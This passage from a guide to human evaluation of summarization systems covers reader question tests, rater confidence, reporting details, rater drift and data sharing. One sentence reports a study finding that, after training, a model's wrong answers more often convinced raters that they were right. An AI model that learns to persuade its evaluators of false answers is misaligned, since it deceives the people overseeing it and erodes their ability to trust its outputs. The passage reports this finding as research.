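For the Harwick story, one group would read a summary, another the article, and a third nothing. Everyone would answer the same questions, written from the list of important points before the question writer saw the summaries. They might be asked when the pool shuts, where to swim in July and how to get there. People who read Summary B could answer all three. People who read Summary A would probably say that there will be nowhere to swim until the council builds the new pool, and would stay at home even though they could take a free bus. The group that read nothing would show how many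 answers people can guess.

The answer options should include "don't know", because a summary that misstates a fact does a different kind of harm from one that omits it: the misinformed reader doesn't know to look elsewhere. Asking readers how confident they are also helps to separate the two cases. Wen and colleagues had raters give their confidence on a five-point scale, and found that after the model was trained, raters were more often confident that a wrong answer was right. They advise caution with these figures because their pay scheme discouraged raters from saying they were unsure.

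When readers are tested on questions they answer from a summary, appeal helps a system only if it makes the summary easier to understand. But a reader who has answered the questions using one summary already knows something about the article, so each system needs different readers for the same article. The people who write the questions also decide what counts as important, and a summary can be useful in ways they didn't ask about.

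### Report what the raters saw

The last step is to describe the evaluation well enough for someone else to judge or repeat it. Mei and colleagues checked papers for 20 such details, and more than half gave seven or fewer. Nearly all named the qualities they had measured, and 77% gave the number of raters. Only about half described the instructions, 46% reported agreement between raters, and 9% gave any statistical measure such as a margin of error. These figures overstate how thorough the reporting was, because a paper got credit for any mention of a detail.

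A report on a summary evaluation should state what was on the screen when raters answered each question. It should give the length of the sources and the median time raters spent, so that readers can judge whether raters had time to read the sources. It should also give rater agreement separately for each quality, state how the researchers chose the raters, and include both raw and corrected error rates, with each system's detection rate and margins of error.

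An evaluation that lasts for months should also show that the raters' standards stayed the same. Stiennon and colleagues checked this by including comparisons between the same baseline model and the reference summaries in most batches. The share of raters who preferred the baseline hardly changed, so a shift in other scores was unlikely to come from a change in the raters' standards.

Missing details make old evaluations hard to check. *Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) came from ReproHum, a project that set out to repeat published human evaluations, and its subtitle says that the reproducibility of earlier evaluations is impossible to assess. Liu and colleagues cite a related warning by Clark and colleagues (2021) that human evaluation isn't a gold standard without proper practices. Better reporting may not be enough, however.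 *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, says that text quality may be inherently hard to measure objectively.

The individual judgements are worth publishing too, because they let other researchers recalculate agreement or apply a different voting rule. Of the 44 papers in Krishna and colleagues' survey that had people evaluate long summaries, only two released this data. When Krishna and colleagues asked some of the other researchers for their data, they heard that it had been lost or that compliance rules prevented sharing it.

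Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own annotation as an example of how short a good report can be. In it they report 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 on yes-or-no questions, but in their methods section they report 81% and 0.51. They have released their annotated dataset, so it may be possible to check which figures are right.
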